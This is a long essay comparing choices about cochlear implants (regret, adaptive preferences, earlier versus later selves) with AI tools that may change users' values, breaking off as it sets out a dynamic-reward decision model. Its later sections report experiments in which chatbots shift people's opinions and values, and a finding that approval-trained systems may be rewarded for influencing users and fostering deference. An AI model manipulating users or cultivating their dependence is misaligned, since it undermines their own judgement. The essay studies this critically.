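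Some people stop using their implants much later. In *Time course from cochlear implant surgery to non-use for congenitally deaf recipients* (2023), Killan, Cao and colleagues searched the records of an English clinic and found 17 people born deaf who had received implants as children and given them up. Half had used the device for more than eight years, and one had used it for 25. Some stopped when they were aged around 9 to 11 and others in early adulthood, which the teenagers in the British interviews had not reached. Killan and colleagues warn that people who stop often lose touch with their clinics, so studies that rely on patients' or parents' reports may miss them. They also found no one born deaf who had received an implant after 2006 and given it up, which suggests that earlier surgery and better support have helped.

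For *Cochlear Implant Nonuse* (2020), Maryam Salehomoum interviewed 11 adults who had stopped using their implants. Their main reasons were that they had gained little hearing and that they had come to identify as deaf or Deaf.

All 17 people in the English records communicated mainly by signing or gesture. Poor results may have led them to rely on signing, but signing also made it possible to stop using the implant. Someone who has only a spoken language can't give up her implant without losing much of her ability to talk to people. One of CIICA's respondents wrote, "without my CI can't do anything." That person was happy with the device and wanted a second one, but the remark also shows how dependence can keep people using an implant even if they don't approve of it.

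Regret is more common among adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak, though they might seem less likely to feel it. Shannon, Schvartz-Leyzac and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of Cochlear Implant Satisfaction and Decisional Regret*, wrote to 128 such adults in America. Of the 38 who completed the regret questionnaire, 11 (29 per cent) had significant regret, defined as a score of at least 20 out of 100. Those 11 had improved at recognising speech nearly as much as the others, but their everyday lives with the implant had fallen further short of what they expected.

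With so few replies, the true rate could be much lower or higher. But these adults could plausibly regret an implant more often than people who got one in infancy, because they remember their lives before the surgery and what they hoped it would do. A person who got her implant at ten months has no such memories, so she has much less to be disappointed by.

### Approving of an implant and being at home with it

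A young woman can be glad of her implant and still feel something is missing. Only about a fifth of the British teenagers called themselves hearing, and the rest saw themselves as deaf or both. "Some days deaf, some days hearing," one said. Schulz, Harzheim and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-centered empirical research on ethically relevant psychosocial and cultural aspects*, reviewed 50 studies of people with cochlear implants and found the same variety. Some users felt closer to the hearing world, some felt at home in both, and some who did not sign felt fully at home in neither. Girardo, an implant user, writes in *Cochlear Implants and Deaf Identity* about being neither "deaf enough" for Deaf culture nor "hearing enough" for everyone else.

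Adolescence can be especially hard. Punch and Hyde (2011), in *Communication, Psychosocial, and Educational Outcomes of Children with Cochlear Implants*, surveyed 247 Australian parents and 151 teachers and interviewed 11 young users. The teachers reported that about one child in three found it hard to make friends with hearing classmates. Some teenagers struggled with being deaf or felt self-conscious about the equipment on their heads.

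What users say about an implant can also depend on when researchers ask. Watson, Verschuur and Lathlean interviewed ten teenage users, four of whom had found the device disappointing at first. All ten later said that it had improved their wellbeing. Those four might have given less favourable answers in the first month.

This is consistent with the high rates of approval, but it suggests that "Were your parents right?" combines several questions. The woman in Vienna who speaks well but had to learn signing in secret could approve of the surgery but deplore the ban on signing.

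### Heather Artinian

The best-known recipient changed her mind more than once. Heather Artinian was born deaf into a New York family with deaf parents and hearing grandparents, and at five she asked for an implant. Josh Aronson's documentary *Sound and Fury* (2000) followed the family's quarrel over her request. Her grandparents wanted her to have the operation, but her parents, Peter and Nita, considered it and refused. The family moved to Maryland, which had a large deaf community and a deaf school the children could attend.

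About three years later the family returned to New York. In her talk *The Heather world*, Artinian recalls that at first she did not want an implant and longed to go back to Maryland. But the children on her street spoke and did not sign, and her father was passed over for promotion because he was deaf. She asked for an implant again, and this time her parents agreed. She had the operation in September 2002, aged nine or ten, after a doctor warned her to expect very little.

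After years of speech therapy, often at nine in the evening after sports practice, she learned to speak and hear well enough to attend an ordinary school. She later graduated from Harvard Law School, where she still used interpreters in class. When people ask which world she belongs to, she answers "the Heather world". "It was never about being hearing," she told Harvard Law School in 2018. She wanted to talk to the majority of people, and compared getting the implant to learning Spanish in a Spanish-speaking country.

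Putz reports in *'Sound and Fury' Update* that Artinian's mother and both of her brothers also got implants. In Aronson's follow-up film (2006), Artinian's father says how glad he is that his children have them. According to Georgetown University's *Deaf Student With Cochlear Implant Argues for Bridging Two Worlds*, hearing people criticised the parents for refusing the implant, and deaf people later criticised them for agreeing to it.

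Artinian is a better witness than most because she remembers living without an implant. But she can compare only a deaf childhood with an adult life that includes an implant. She never lived as an adult among signers in Maryland, and she might have been just as pleased with that life. Her wishes also changed with her surroundings. She did not want an implant when she was used to waiters and classmates who could sign, but she wanted one once she lived among people who couldn't.

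In 2000, at the time of the first film, Peter Artinian opposed implant surgery for his children partly because they were doing well with sign language and had high self-esteem. A few years later, he told Putz that they were happy with their implants and "because they are happy, I have no regrets." He was probably right about how they were doing both times. But their well-being can't show which decision was better, because he gave it as a reason for both.

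### When both possible adults approve

The evidence about deaf adults without implants is more scattered, but much of it is also positive. Most deaf adults declined implants when surgeons first offered them. Henry Adler, a deaf scientist who trained in a laboratory that studied hearing loss, titled his 2020 essay *Cochlear implants are not my thing… yet*. Business Insider's *Why some people turned down a 'medical miracle'* describes others who preferred to stay deaf. Schulz and colleagues cite a study in which people with implants felt more limited by their hearing loss than deaf people without them did. Self-selection affects this evidence too, since a deaf person who is proud of her life is more likely to write about it than one who is lonely.

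Suppose better surveys confirmed that most people approve of whichever upbringing they had. Parents could not then choose between an implant and signing by asking which their daughter would later be glad of, because she would probably be glad of either. Parents may not notice this if they have met satisfied implant users but nobody who is glad to have grown up signing.

The child's later approval could guide her parents if she would approve of one choice but not the other. If she would be glad of an implant but would resent having grown up without one, her parents would have a good reason to choose it.

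In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Elizabeth Harman argues that people often approve of how things turned out because they reasonably become attached to the lives they actually have. A deaf woman may love her husband, whom she met at a Deaf club, and would not exchange her life for one in which she could hear but never met him. Her preference is reasonable, but it would have been a poor reason for her parents to refuse an implant, since she would have had other people to love if she had received one. Likewise, an implant user who met her husband in a choir may reasonably prefer the life she has, but that preference would have been a poor reason for her parents to choose the implant.

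### Adaptive preferences

Perhaps one of the two women approves only because her preferences have adjusted to the options she has. Preferences formed this way are called adaptive. The standard example is Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster distinguished this process from deliberately learning to value what one can get. The fox doesn't set out to stop wanting grapes; his preference changes without his noticing, and this spares him frustration. Elster thought an outsider could rule out adaptive preference if the person had been free to take the other option and still didn't want it.

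The economist Amartya Sen was concerned that adaptation can hide deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier. A government relying on these reports would have sent doctors to the widowers rather than the widows.

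Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, concluded in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, rather than how satisfied they are. Her list of abilities that everyone should have includes being able to use the senses. A supporter of implants could cite that entry, but Nussbaum also lists forming attachments and taking part in social life, and for some deaf children signing is the surest way to both.

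The theory could be used to support implants, since a signer who says she doesn't miss music sounds a little like the fox. Elizabeth Barnes, who defends the view that disability is a mere difference, argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that people who explain disabled people's contentment this way often assume what they are trying to prove. Everyone adapts to the body she has, including people who hear. Outsiders usually call the result a distorted preference only if they already believe the body is a bad one to have. Someone who thought it unfortunate to be gay could dismiss gay people's contentment in the same way.

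People can therefore make the same charge against either woman. An implant user who says she doesn't want to sign may have adjusted to parents who never gave her the chance, just as the signer may have adjusted to not hearing. Elster's test can't settle whether either did, because neither woman was ever free to choose the alternative: the sensitive period for it had ended before either could choose for herself.

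The finding that implant users feel more limited than other deaf people also fits both accounts. Deaf people without implants may have lowered their expectations, or implant users may compare themselves with hearing classmates and notice each time they fall behind. Deciding between these accounts requires a reason other than the women's satisfaction to think that one of them has lost something important. Sen had such a reason in the widows' case, because people can measure illness without asking the patient how she feels. Language deprivation is similar, since a test can show that a child has no full language. No such test can show whether a fluent signer is worse off for not hearing.

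### Choosing without knowing what it is like

An adult can at least ask what he wants, but L. A. Paul argues that this will not help him much. Under the usual theory of rational choice, he multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The deaf man in Paul's example can't assign these values because he doesn't know what hearing will be like. He also expects his preferences to change, so even if he correctly forecast his future satisfaction, he would not know whether to go by his present preferences or his new ones.

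In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines that people can choose to become vampires. All your friends have done it and tell you they love it. They are sincere, but they now have vampires' tastes, so you can't tell whether the change improved their lives or only their opinion of being vampires. A deaf man who still has a signer's values faces a similar difficulty with reports from satisfied implant users. Paul also points out that parents have an extra problem, because hearing parents don't know what it is like to grow up deaf and deaf parents don't know what it is like to hear.

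Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. That seems right for a curious adult, and it resembles Artinian's reason for going ahead when her doctor expected little. It doesn't help with a baby, who can't want such a discovery. Her parents could want it on her behalf, but growing up deaf would be a discovery too.

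People often have to act without knowing how much they will like something, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks they can treat this like any other uncertainty. Suppose the deaf man learns that 70 per cent of people like him rate life with an implant at 9 out of 10 and the others rate it at 4. His expected rating is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, which he can work out without imagining any sounds. Surveys of recipients help if the people who answered resemble him. But the calculation only predicts what his later self will think, and he still has to decide how much that should count.

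### How much should the earlier self count?

Derek Parfit's examples support opposite answers to this question. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that as a young man he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still care about it later. Now he is older and has no wish to write poems. Most people would say that his old desire gives him no reason to write any.

The same book describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade with age, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to, and says that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man she married as gone. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Many readers feel she should refuse.

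The promise explains only part of the difference. The young poet wanted a career, whereas the young Russian thought that keeping the land was wrong. A person can drop a taste without having been mistaken, but he can't easily give equal weight to values he now rejects. The middle-aged Russian may think his young self was naive, and his young self would think him corrupt. Neither can judge neutrally, because each relies on the values he has at the time. Helen's pride in remembering her friends was closer to an ideal than a taste, though she never asked anyone to hold her to it.

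In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes treating a person's earlier and later selves somewhat like members of a committee. Each self has a weight and gives every option a score, and the person chooses the option whose scores have the highest weighted average.

Suppose the deaf man rates refusing the implant 8 and getting it 5. If he gets it, his later self will rate it 9. If he refuses, his values won't change, so his later self will still rate refusal 8. Let *w* be the weight of the earlier self, between 0 and 1, and 1 − *w* the weight of the later self.

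- The implant scores 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*.
- Refusing scores 8*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8.

The implant is the better choice only if 9 − 4*w* is greater than 8, that is, if *w* is less than 1/4. With equal weights the implant scores 7 and he should refuse it, even though he would be happier with it and would say so afterwards.

The arithmetic doesn't determine who should choose *w*. Pettigrew allows a range of reasonable weights, so the man deciding about the surgery has to choose one. But he is still the earlier self, which is like letting one member of the committee decide how many votes everyone gets. The later self would probably choose a low *w* and conclude that the surgery was right.

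One could avoid this by weighting each self by how long it lasts. A man of thirty may live another fifty years with the implant, so *w* would be close to zero and the method would favour the implant. But it would also favour a drug that made him delighted with anything at all, since he would then give his life a 10 for fifty years. Anyone able to change people's standards could justify the change by those people's later approval, which is a serious problem for AI systems trained on users' approval. The earlier self needs some weight to guard against this, though the drug example doesn't show how much.

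The comparison also depends on a 9 from the later self meaning as much as a 9 from the earlier one. Suppose the man scores everything one point more generously after the operation. His 9 is then worth 8 on the old scale, and the implant scores 8 − 3*w*, which can never beat 8. If he instead becomes stricter by a point, his 9 is worth 10, and the implant scores 10 − 5*w*, which beats 8 whenever *w* is below 2/5. A one-point shift in how he uses the scale can therefore change the result, and he might not notice the shift.

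One remedy Pettigrew discusses is to look for things whose value to the person has not changed. If a bad toothache and a good meal matter to the man as much as they did before, we can adjust the two scales until the gap between the meal and the toothache is the same on both. This is sensible when only some parts of a person's life have changed. But it relies on a judgement about what stayed the same, and a large enough change could leave too little to compare.

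A baby is a harder case. She has no earlier scores, so *w* is zero and the method compares only the two adults she could become. If the adult with an implant would rate her life at 9 and the signing adult would rate hers at 8, the method favours the implant by one point. But the two women would have grown up with different languages, friends and expectations. They would have no shared adult past to use in adjusting their scales, so it would be rash to conclude from a one-point difference that the life with an implant is better.

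### Regret is better evidence than approval

If people tend to approve of whatever life they had, their approval is weak evidence that the change was right, but their disapproval can be stronger evidence that it was wrong. Suppose an implant is the better choice for 100 of 200 children and the worse choice for the other 100. Later, 95 of the children it suits approve, and so do 90 of those it doesn't suit, because they have grown attached to their lives. The implant was the better choice for 95 of the 185 who approve, or 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent we would have guessed without asking. It was the worse choice for ten of the 15 who disapprove, or 67 per cent.

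Disapproval can also mislead, for example when someone blames the implant for loneliness that has another cause. But a researcher who reports that 93 per cent of recipients approve should spend much of her time studying the other 7 per cent and the people who never replied.

High approval is still good evidence that a life is bearable. If implants regularly left people in pain or despair, far fewer would praise them, even allowing for adaptation and missing replies. The same holds for approval from people who grew up deaf with a full sign language. A parent who fears that either choice will ruin her child's life can take comfort from adults who have lived well with it, but their contentment doesn't prove that the other choice would have been worse.

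People who have lived with an implant are also the best source on how to improve life with one. CIICA's respondents wanted affordable repairs, spare processors and the chance to meet other users. Judging by the records of people who stopped using their implants, more help might be useful when users start secondary school and when they leave it. Clinics can act on such complaints, and schools on those of children who sign, without first deciding whether it is better to hear.

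## Do AI tools change what their users want, and is that like getting an implant?

Helen and her change of heart are invented. There is little point in comparing AI tools with implants unless the tools change their users' values. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a single conversation with an AI system can change people's opinions, and that part of the change can last for weeks. There is much less evidence that these systems change people's values.

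### The tools in late 2026

AI augments people mostly through chatbots on ordinary screens. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. Early users mostly wanted help with work, but people increasingly ask for comfort, advice about health and money, or a second opinion on a decision.

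AI glasses are far less common. The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million pairs shipped in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*. Meta shipped over 80 per cent of them. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, reports that another firm, Counterpoint, put the growth at 263 per cent and found that 96 per cent of the glasses had no display. Helen's pair, which talks to her through an earpiece, is close to the usual kind.

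Some hearing aids now contain neural networks, programs trained on many recordings to separate speech from background noise. The developer's choice of recordings influences which sounds the wearer hears clearly. A program that favours the nearest voice suits dinner with a friend better than a walk in the woods, though the wearer can usually change the setting.

Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands or words, are still experimental. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that found 67 people with implants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another with broader criteria that found 214. In November 2026 Neuralink, a company founded by Elon Musk, said that US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind that can lead to a licence. More than 30 people had taken part in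 its earlier work. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that nobody has approved the implant for sale.

A few people already rely on such devices at home. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that weakens the muscles, and can no longer speak clearly. When he tries to talk, electrodes pick up activity in the part of his brain that controls speech, and software turns it into words and reads them aloud in a copy of his old voice. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he used the system for more than 3,800 hours in almost 23 months. He rated 79 per cent of some 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct.

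Nearly all the evidence about influence on users comes from chatbots, so any conclusion about glasses or brain implants has to be tentative.

### Changed opinions

An opinion is a view on one question, while a value guides a person's choices on many. Helen's opinion would change if her glasses persuaded her that a friend was exaggerating his father's illness, but one of her values would change if she came to care less about sick people in general.

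The best evidence about opinions comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which AI systems were instructed to persuade British adults of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after exchanging between two and ten messages with the system. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points further than a fixed AI-written message did, making it 41 per cent more persuasive. These figures imply the conversation moved people about ten points in total. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained, or roughly four points.

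Other effects have faded more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. When the researchers contacted participants again, about 14 per cent of the AI's persuasive effect remained. In one study, AI and professional fundraisers both tried to get people to donate to Save the Children, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

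The systems in these experiments had instructions to persuade, and Helen's glasses have none. Writing assistants are a closer comparison, because people use them to express their own views. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Afterwards, their attitudes leaned the same way. Most hadn't noticed the influence, and warning them about it did not help. The same suggestions influenced people more when they were interactive than when they were shown as fixed text.

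Researchers instructed those assistants to favor one side, but an assistant without such instructions may favor one too. In a 2026 study, people wrote with an assistant that completed their sentences with arguments for or against social media. *Reactive Writers*, the paper on that study, points out that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to choose which examples and arguments to offer.

AI help can also change what people appear to think without changing what they actually think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) is about how readers form a different impression of a writer and her opinions when she has used an AI tool. Anyone tracking people's views through their emails or posts could mistake this effect for a real change of mind.

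### Changed values

Rahman and colleagues measured values directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise three people with real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. Before giving their second piece of advice, 150 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The systems had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written account of the considerations. After each dilemma, everyone answered part of a standard values questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 6.

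The people who had talked to an AI system gave more weight to personal concerns, relative to social ones, than they had before. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than among the readers, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by psychologists' standards. It came mainly from a greater interest in success and status, while their concern for other people hardly fell. All three systems moved people in much the same direction. By the next dilemma, which people handled without AI, the difference from the readers had disappeared.

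The people who talked also spent nearly four minutes longer on the task, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift. Even if the conversation caused all of it, the experiment shows a change in which values people had most in mind, not in what they cared about in the long run. A brief shift can still have lasting results if someone accepts the job in another city before it wears off.

Teng and colleagues found longer-lasting changes, though in judgements about particular cases rather than in broad values. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgement, and others with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5 on the nine-point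 scale, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

Average ratings for acts that people had judged leniently rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings for acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The neutral conversations produced no significant change, and people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But the persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. Ratings in the neutral conversations started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. The researchers report that further analyses rule out this explanation, but a test in which the chatbot pushed some people away from the middle would be more convincing.

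If the chatbot had changed a general moral value, people would probably also have wanted different punishments for the wrongdoers, but the results on punishment were inconsistent. It seems more likely that people remembered good arguments about a particular manager than that they came to care more or less about fairness.

The change most like Helen's may be a growing taste for the tool itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some had to discuss personal matters, some impersonal ones, and others could discuss whatever they liked. Beforehand, participants said whether they would choose an AI system, a human or both for various conversations, including ones about personal problems. In the trial, using AI for emotional support shifted these preferences even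 in people who had not chosen to use it that way. Over the years, a person's preference about whom to confide in could also affect how much she values her friends, but nobody has yet followed users for long enough to find out.

### Handing over the judgement

Experiments show how AI systems can affect people, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had an AI model classify the conversations. Its ratings on a four-level severity scale were usually within one level of human ratings.

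They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to actions they would not endorse, or to value judgements that were not their own. The main sign of the third risk was a user letting Claude make her moral judgements, for instance by repeatedly asking whether she was in the wrong or whether her partner was abusive, and accepting the answer. Severe cases of this kind occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Users who let Claude make their moral judgements had nearly always asked it for a verdict.

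The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably become distorted, but they did find a few distorted beliefs and actions. For example, some users sent messages in Claude's words and then regretted it, with complaints such as "It wasn't me." But the method could detect distorted values only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. A person whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret, so a lack of complaints is little evidence of whether this happened.

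Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as a harm only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation may therefore be no worse off. For Helen, the result depends on whether we apply her old values or her new ones. When she bought the glasses, remembering her friends' troubles was part of how she acted on her values, so losing the skill would have counted as a harm. Two years later she no longer cares about doing it unaided, so by her new values she has lost nothing important.

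### What deep brain stimulation does to people

Adults have used deep brain stimulation for decades, and it acts on the brain more directly than any chatbot can. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain to deliver small electric pulses, most often to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Jha, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust*, report that more than 244,000 people have benefited since US regulators first approved it in 1997. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation* notes that many candidates worry the treatment will change who they are.

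The findings conflict. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes 49 people with Parkinson's who named the characteristics they most feared losing. After treatment, both the patients and their caregivers reported more of those characteristics. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* covers 32 patients, 17 with electrodes and 15 with a pump that delivers medication. Patients and relatives agreed that the patients had become less conscientious and more prone to negative feelings.

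Electrodes can't have caused the changes in the patients who had pumps. Parkinson's and the drugs for it can also alter personality, as *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* points out, so comparing patients before and after surgery cannot isolate the effect of stimulation. The studies also measure different things; a patient could keep the sense of humour she was afraid of losing and still become less organised.

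For psychiatric patients, a personality change may be the purpose of treatment. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports on interviews with six patients and five carers. Patients who improved felt reconnected with who they had been before the illness, but still far from who they wanted to be. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that much of the ethical worry about personality is speculative, and that patients with fewer intrusive thoughts may be better able to act on their own wishes.

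These patients had usually asked for the change beforehand, or at least for relief from an illness that was already changing them. Cases are harder when stimulation produces wishes the patient never asked for. In 2004, Dutch doctors described such a case, a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's who became manic under stimulation and was not helped by medication. Without enough stimulation, he could think clearly but was bedridden. His doctors asked him what he wanted while he was in that state and competent to decide. He chose stimulation and life in a psychiatric hospital over being clear-headed but helpless in a nursing home.

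His doctors could bring back his earlier self and ask him, which nobody can do for an adult who got a cochlear implant as a baby. Helen's case is in between, because she can take off her glasses at any time but will still think her old pride was vanity.

### Values she already had

Unlike a baby, Helen can say what matters to her before the change. She can also borrow a pair for a week, and because no sensitive period is running out, she loses little by waiting a year. The AI case is easier in this respect, because a developer can find out what users care about and warn them if the product tends to change it.

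Once Helen's values have changed, though, her case is harder than the baby's. Her earlier self had views and would have objected, so anyone who sides with the contented later Helen has to overrule her earlier self. Parents who side with a contented adult implant user don't have to overrule anyone, because the baby's earlier self had no weight in Pettigrew's calculation.

Adults' values may also be harder to change than those of young children, which are still forming. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had disappeared by the next task.

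### One operation and thousands of suggestions

Parents who choose an implant make many later decisions about therapy, schools and signing, but the operation happens on a set date. Before then, someone has to explain the risks and ask for their consent. Helen also chose to buy her glasses on a particular day, but thousands of small prompts over two years changed her, and none of them was important enough on its own to ask her about.

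Whether small effects add up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose an assistant moves a user's attitude by a tenth of a point a day on a 100-point scale, too little for her or most experimenters to notice, and the effect fades steadily, so that 40 per cent of it remains after a month, as in the political experiments. Each day she keeps about 97 per cent of the previous day's total shift. The total levels off at about 3.3 points (0.1 ÷ 0.03), when the daily loss equals the daily push. If each push fades within the hour, almost nothing builds up, however long she uses the assistant.

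This calculation assumes that the pushes add up and always go in the same direction. Nobody has tested whether they add up over years. Rahman and colleagues found that three companies' systems moved people in a similar direction, so switching between assistants might not cancel the effect.

The number of small decisions makes meaningful consent harder, but it also makes mistakes easier to correct. A user can change a setting in the third month, while surgeons can't restore natural hearing that an operation destroyed. But the user has to notice the mistake first, and in the experiments, people's opinions of a chatbot gave little indication of how much it had influenced them.

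People can also become less independent of an implanted device. *Consent in flux* argues that a person may come to experience a brain-computer interface as part of herself, and that this can undermine her informed consent. If so, asking for her consent again a year later would not fully solve the problem, because she would be deciding whether to give up something that feels like part of her body.

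An AI assistant also supplies its own content. A cochlear implant transmits what a girl's family and friends say, and it affects her values mainly through the life it makes possible. Helen's glasses, by contrast, select which facts about her friends to mention. If they usually suggest asking about holidays rather than sick parents, her friendships may become more cheerful and less close without her ever deciding that they should. This makes the AI case harder, because whoever designs the suggestions influences Helen directly.

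### A device that learns what users approve of

Audiologists adjust an implant to make the sound clear and comfortable, not to make a girl glad that she has the implant. Many AI systems, however, are trained partly on users' approval, which can reward a system for influencing its users as well as for serving them.

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. The researchers also tested a program that scores answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave riskier ones higher scores. Some users may like to defer to someone else, which can be reasonable. But training an assistant on their approval may make it encourage even more deference.

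This difference does the most to make the AI case harder. An implant user may approve of her implant because people grow attached to the lives they have, but nobody designed the implant to produce that approval. When an AI system has been trained on approval, its users' satisfaction may partly reflect how well that training worked. Developers can do something about this because they choose what to train on, whereas nobody can choose whether people grow attached to their lives.

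### Restoring an ability or exceeding it

Therapy usually means treating a disease or impairment to bring someone closer to normal functioning, while enhancement means improving people who are not ill or taking them beyond what is normal. The American philosopher Norman Daniels argued that societies owe their members therapy in particular, because normal functioning gives people a fair share of the opportunities open to others. On this view, an implant counts as therapy even for a girl born deaf, who never lost her hearing, because most people can hear.

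Some AI aids restore a lost ability, and others give people more than they had before. Harrell's interface restores his speech. Helen's glasses at first made up for her forgetting names, but they now give her a better memory for acquaintances than she had at twenty. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, can move a cursor by thought, but Musk hopes to go further. Vance's *The Merge* describes Musk's belief that humans and machines may become one.

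Critics say the line between therapy and enhancement doesn't mark a moral difference. The paediatricians David Allen and Norman Fost imagined two 11-year-old boys who will both grow to about 160 centimetres. One lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour, while the other has very short parents. Treating the first boy counts as therapy and treating the second as enhancement, although both face the same teasing and difficulty reaching shelves. Vaccines are another awkward case, since they give healthy people resistance to disease they would not normally have. Savulescu and Kahane would drop the distinction and ask whether an intervention makes a person's life go better. Many Deaf critics object to the distinction because, if hearing is normal by definition, deafness counts as an impairment regardless of how deaf people live.

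Allen and Fost's example of the boys shows that the distinction between treatment and enhancement is a poor guide to who deserves help, but the distinction is still useful for judging how much anyone knows beforehand. Hearing parents don't know what an implant sounds like, but they know a great deal about life in a hearing society, and millions of hearing adults can tell a deaf teenager about it. The decision is harder when an AI aid goes beyond ordinary abilities, because fewer people can say what life with it is like. For example, nobody has grown old with a machine that remembers every acquaintance.

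Refusing an enhancement should be easier than refusing therapy. Ruth, the friend who doesn't want the glasses, has an ordinary memory, so nobody could accuse her of neglecting herself by refusing them. But what counts as ordinary can change. If most people her age could name everyone they had met, a doctor using Daniels's standard might describe her memory as impaired, and a clinic might offer her the glasses as therapy.

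### When the maker withdraws

An implant user depends on a company for parts, repairs and software, and the company can stop providing them. The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave limited artificial vision to people with an inherited eye disease. More than 350 people received one. According to Fierce Biotech, the company began to phase out the device in 2019, nearly collapsed, and then planned a merger with a firm that made drug-delivery implants. Users could no longer get upgrades or repairs.

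Ross Doerr, one of the users, had agreed to surgery partly because the company promised lifetime support, a promise it could not keep. He told reporters that "lifetime" turned out to mean "the life of the company making the promise", according to Science Friday. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg asks what responsibility a maker has for devices that become part of people.

A device can also stop working for its user without a bankruptcy. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in the Netherlands who used a brain-computer interface at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Seven and a half years after it was implanted, she stopped using it because she could no longer control it reliably, although nobody found a technical fault.

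Helen is better off than these users in one way, because she can replace her glasses without surgery and choose among several makers. But the company probably stores the notes about her friends, and another maker's glasses may not be able to read them. She has also lost the habit of remembering these things herself. If the company closes, she could lose both her device and much of what she knew about her friends.

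The maker can also change the glasses while they keep working. An Argus II user knew when the implant broke, but Helen may not notice if an update, sent to every wearer the same night, makes her glasses recommend shorter conversations or mention a sponsor's restaurant when she is arranging to meet a friend. Dependence on the maker is therefore harder to detect in the AI case, although it is easier to escape.

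Xing and colleagues propose that doctors record, before an operation, what a patient can fall back on if a brain-computer interface stops working. Helen could do something similar when she buys her glasses. She could ask for a plain copy of her notes to keep at home, and keep learning the names of the friends she would most hate to forget.

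## Which self should an AI serve when preferences change?

If a tool can change what its users want, its developer has to decide which of those wants the tool should serve. Pettigrew's method of weighting earlier and later selves lets the person making the choice set the weights. A developer usually has to set them in advance, because training needs a rule that scores everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules, assuming for the sake of argument that the developer already knew what each user would want at every stage. They found that each rule either encourages influence that users may object to or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

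### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe learning from rewards with a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. A fixed reward function scores each step. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

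Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

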